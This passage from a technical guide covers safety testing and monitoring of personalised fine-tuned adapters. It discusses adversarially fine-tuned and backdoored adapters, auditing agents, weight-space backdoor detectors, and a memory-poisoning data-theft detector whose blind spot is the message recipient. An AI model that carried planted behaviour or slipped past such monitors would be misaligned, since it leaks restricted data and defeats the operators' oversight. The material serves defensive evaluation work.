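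After four training passes through one dataset, the smaller model fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the unsafe requests, depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests with the same data and settings. Results also varied when the same model was tested repeatedly, generally more after fine-tuning than before. When asked for abuse aimed at foreign students, one fine-tuned model refused in one run and wrote racist abuse in another.

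Fine-tuning still increased harmfulness substantially for all four combinations of model and dataset, so the loss of safety was more than measurement noise. But a single run isn't enough to determine how large the loss is. If a company trains Alice's adapter once and sees a 5-point improvement over last month's version, the improvement may be due only to the random seed. Training several copies is practical for one small adapter, but hardly for thousands.

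Results from open models may not carry over to a provider's fine-tuning service. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI, the model's harmfulness score fell. They suspect that OpenAI applies additional safety measures during training or use, which customers cannot inspect.

### An agent that audits adapters

Fixed test questions can miss behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, instead tested models with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read the training data, query the model before and after fine-tuning, and adapt a set of harmful requests to anything suspicious it found. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

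One study tested an auditing method on eight models fine-tuned to be harmful and five with benign training, running 20 audits of each model with each set of tools. The training sets for the harmful models had passed ordinary content checks.

| Tools | Harmful models detected with no false alarms | With 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
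| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Full set of tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Ten audits pooled, with training data and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% |

The results support giving auditors the training data and combining several audits. The evidence for the 1% false-alarm rate is weaker, because it comes from one alarm in 100 audits of only five benign models. Suppose a company has 1,000 adapters, five of them deliberately corrupted. At the rates for the full set of tools, it should expect to catch about three of the five and get about ten false alarms. It could investigate those 13 adapters by hand, but it couldn't treat the other 987 as safe, because about two of them would be corrupted.

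Some of the false alarms would be useful to this company. The auditor sometimes gave a benign model a high score because harmless training had weakened its refusals. Egler and colleagues count these scores as mistakes because they were looking for deliberate attacks, but an operator would want to know that the refusals had weakened. They also say that subtle, unintended losses of safety remain difficult to detect. The company could also give an auditor its own rules, though their experiments did not include this.

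### Thousands of adapters

Suppose a larger company has 2,000 personal adapters. Running 300 requests in four conditions for every adapter would require 2.4 million answers per rule. The company can run the full test on only some adapters, so it has to combine those tests with quick checks of all 2,000.

One easy check is whether the adapter was built for the base model on which the software loads it. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes an audit of 80 randomly chosen public adapters. Only six passed for the base model they were supposed to fit. In further samples, many of the adapters that loaded had been built for a different base model or version. A company that trains its own adapters should do much better, but when it upgrades the base model, none of its existing adapters will match.

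Another option is to screen the weights without running the model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) calibrates a detector on 400 benign adapters for each of three small models. The detector cleanly separated benign adapters from ones with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a particular trigger. Because it looks for statistical traces of planted behaviour, a pass is only weak evidence that harmless letters haven't weakened the approval rule.

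The company should first run full tests on the adapters that could do the most damage. These include adapters for people who can submit payments or open restricted files, adapters trained on unusual data, and those whose answers have moved furthest from the base model's. The company should also test a random sample of the rest. If 60 randomly chosen adapters all pass, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad adapters is about 5% by the rule of three, or 100 of the 2,000. A random sample helps estimate how common bad adapters are, but a sample of 60 has only a 3% chance of including any particular one.

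An average can hide a single adapter that often breaks a rule. If 999 adapters break the rule 0.1% of the time and one breaks it 50% of the time, the average is 0.15%. The company would see only a tiny increase, even though one employee's assistant broke the rule in half of the relevant requests. It should therefore report the worst results and the number of adapters above the limit, alongside the average.

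The adapters with the worst results also need retesting with new requests, to find out which are really worse. If 1,000 adapters all have a true violation rate of 1% and the company tests each with 20 requests, about 17 will break the rule at least twice by chance and appear to have a rate of 10% or more. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), at the US standards agency NIST, describe statistical models that divide the variation in benchmark results by source. A company could use them to separate differences between adapters from differences between requests.

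### Monitoring after release

Tests before release can't reproduce everything that employees will ask, and a system's answers vary. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also from NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give both as reasons to keep measuring a system after release. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, they still list basic questions as open, such as how often to monitor and how to balance automated checks with human ones.

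For each request, the company's software should log the versions of the base model, adapter and system prompt, and which memories and documents it loaded. If an employee reports a bad letter, testers can then replay the request in the four conditions, several times each, with the payment and e-mail tools disconnected. The logs may contain restricted information, so they need the same access controls as the documents.

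The company can also repeat a fixed set of tests every week and after every change to the base model, system prompt or permissions. For a small random share of ordinary requests, it could generate a second answer without personalisation that only the testers see. Comparing the two answers would show whether erosion is growing on the requests employees actually make.

Alarms need testing on ordinary work. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) re-examines a detector for data theft through an agent's memory. The detector's original false-alarm rate was measured on attacked sessions in which no data had leaked. In harmless sessions, it fired whenever an agent sent a message after looking something up in memory, as an assistant does when it e-mails a team about a deadline. Only the recipient distinguished such a message from a theft, and the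 detector did not check the recipient. The company's own alarm should therefore compare recipients with the access lists of the documents used.

### Signs of trouble and what to do

When a restricted fact or a payment is involved, the company should stop the affected function first and look for the cause afterwards.

| Sign | Immediate response | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's answer contains a figure that matches the pay file | Block the adapter and documents used for that answer, and save the logs | Check Bob's permissions and what the software loaded, then tell Dana if the leak is real |
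| The payment service rejects more of the assistant's calls than usual | Disconnect the payment tool for the affected users | Replay the rejected requests in the four conditions |
| The assistant skips confirmations for one employee | Switch off that employee's memory and adapter | Restore them one at a time in a test copy, then delete the note or roll back the adapter |
| Private details appear in unrelated drafts | Stop loading memory for that kind of task | Correct the selection of memories and repeat the disclosure test |
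| The assistant refuses more permitted requests | Return to the previous version if work is suffering | Test harmful and harmless requests together before adjusting anything |
| A score changes although nobody changed the system | Keep the current version unless the change concerns a serious rule | Repeat the test and have a person check the grader's verdicts |
| The provider replaces the base model | Keep the old model if possible, otherwise switch off the adapters | Retrain the adapters and run the release test again |
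| An alarm fires on many ordinary conversations | Keep the access checks on and review the most serious alarms by hand | Measure the false-alarm rate on harmless traffic and adjust the alarm |
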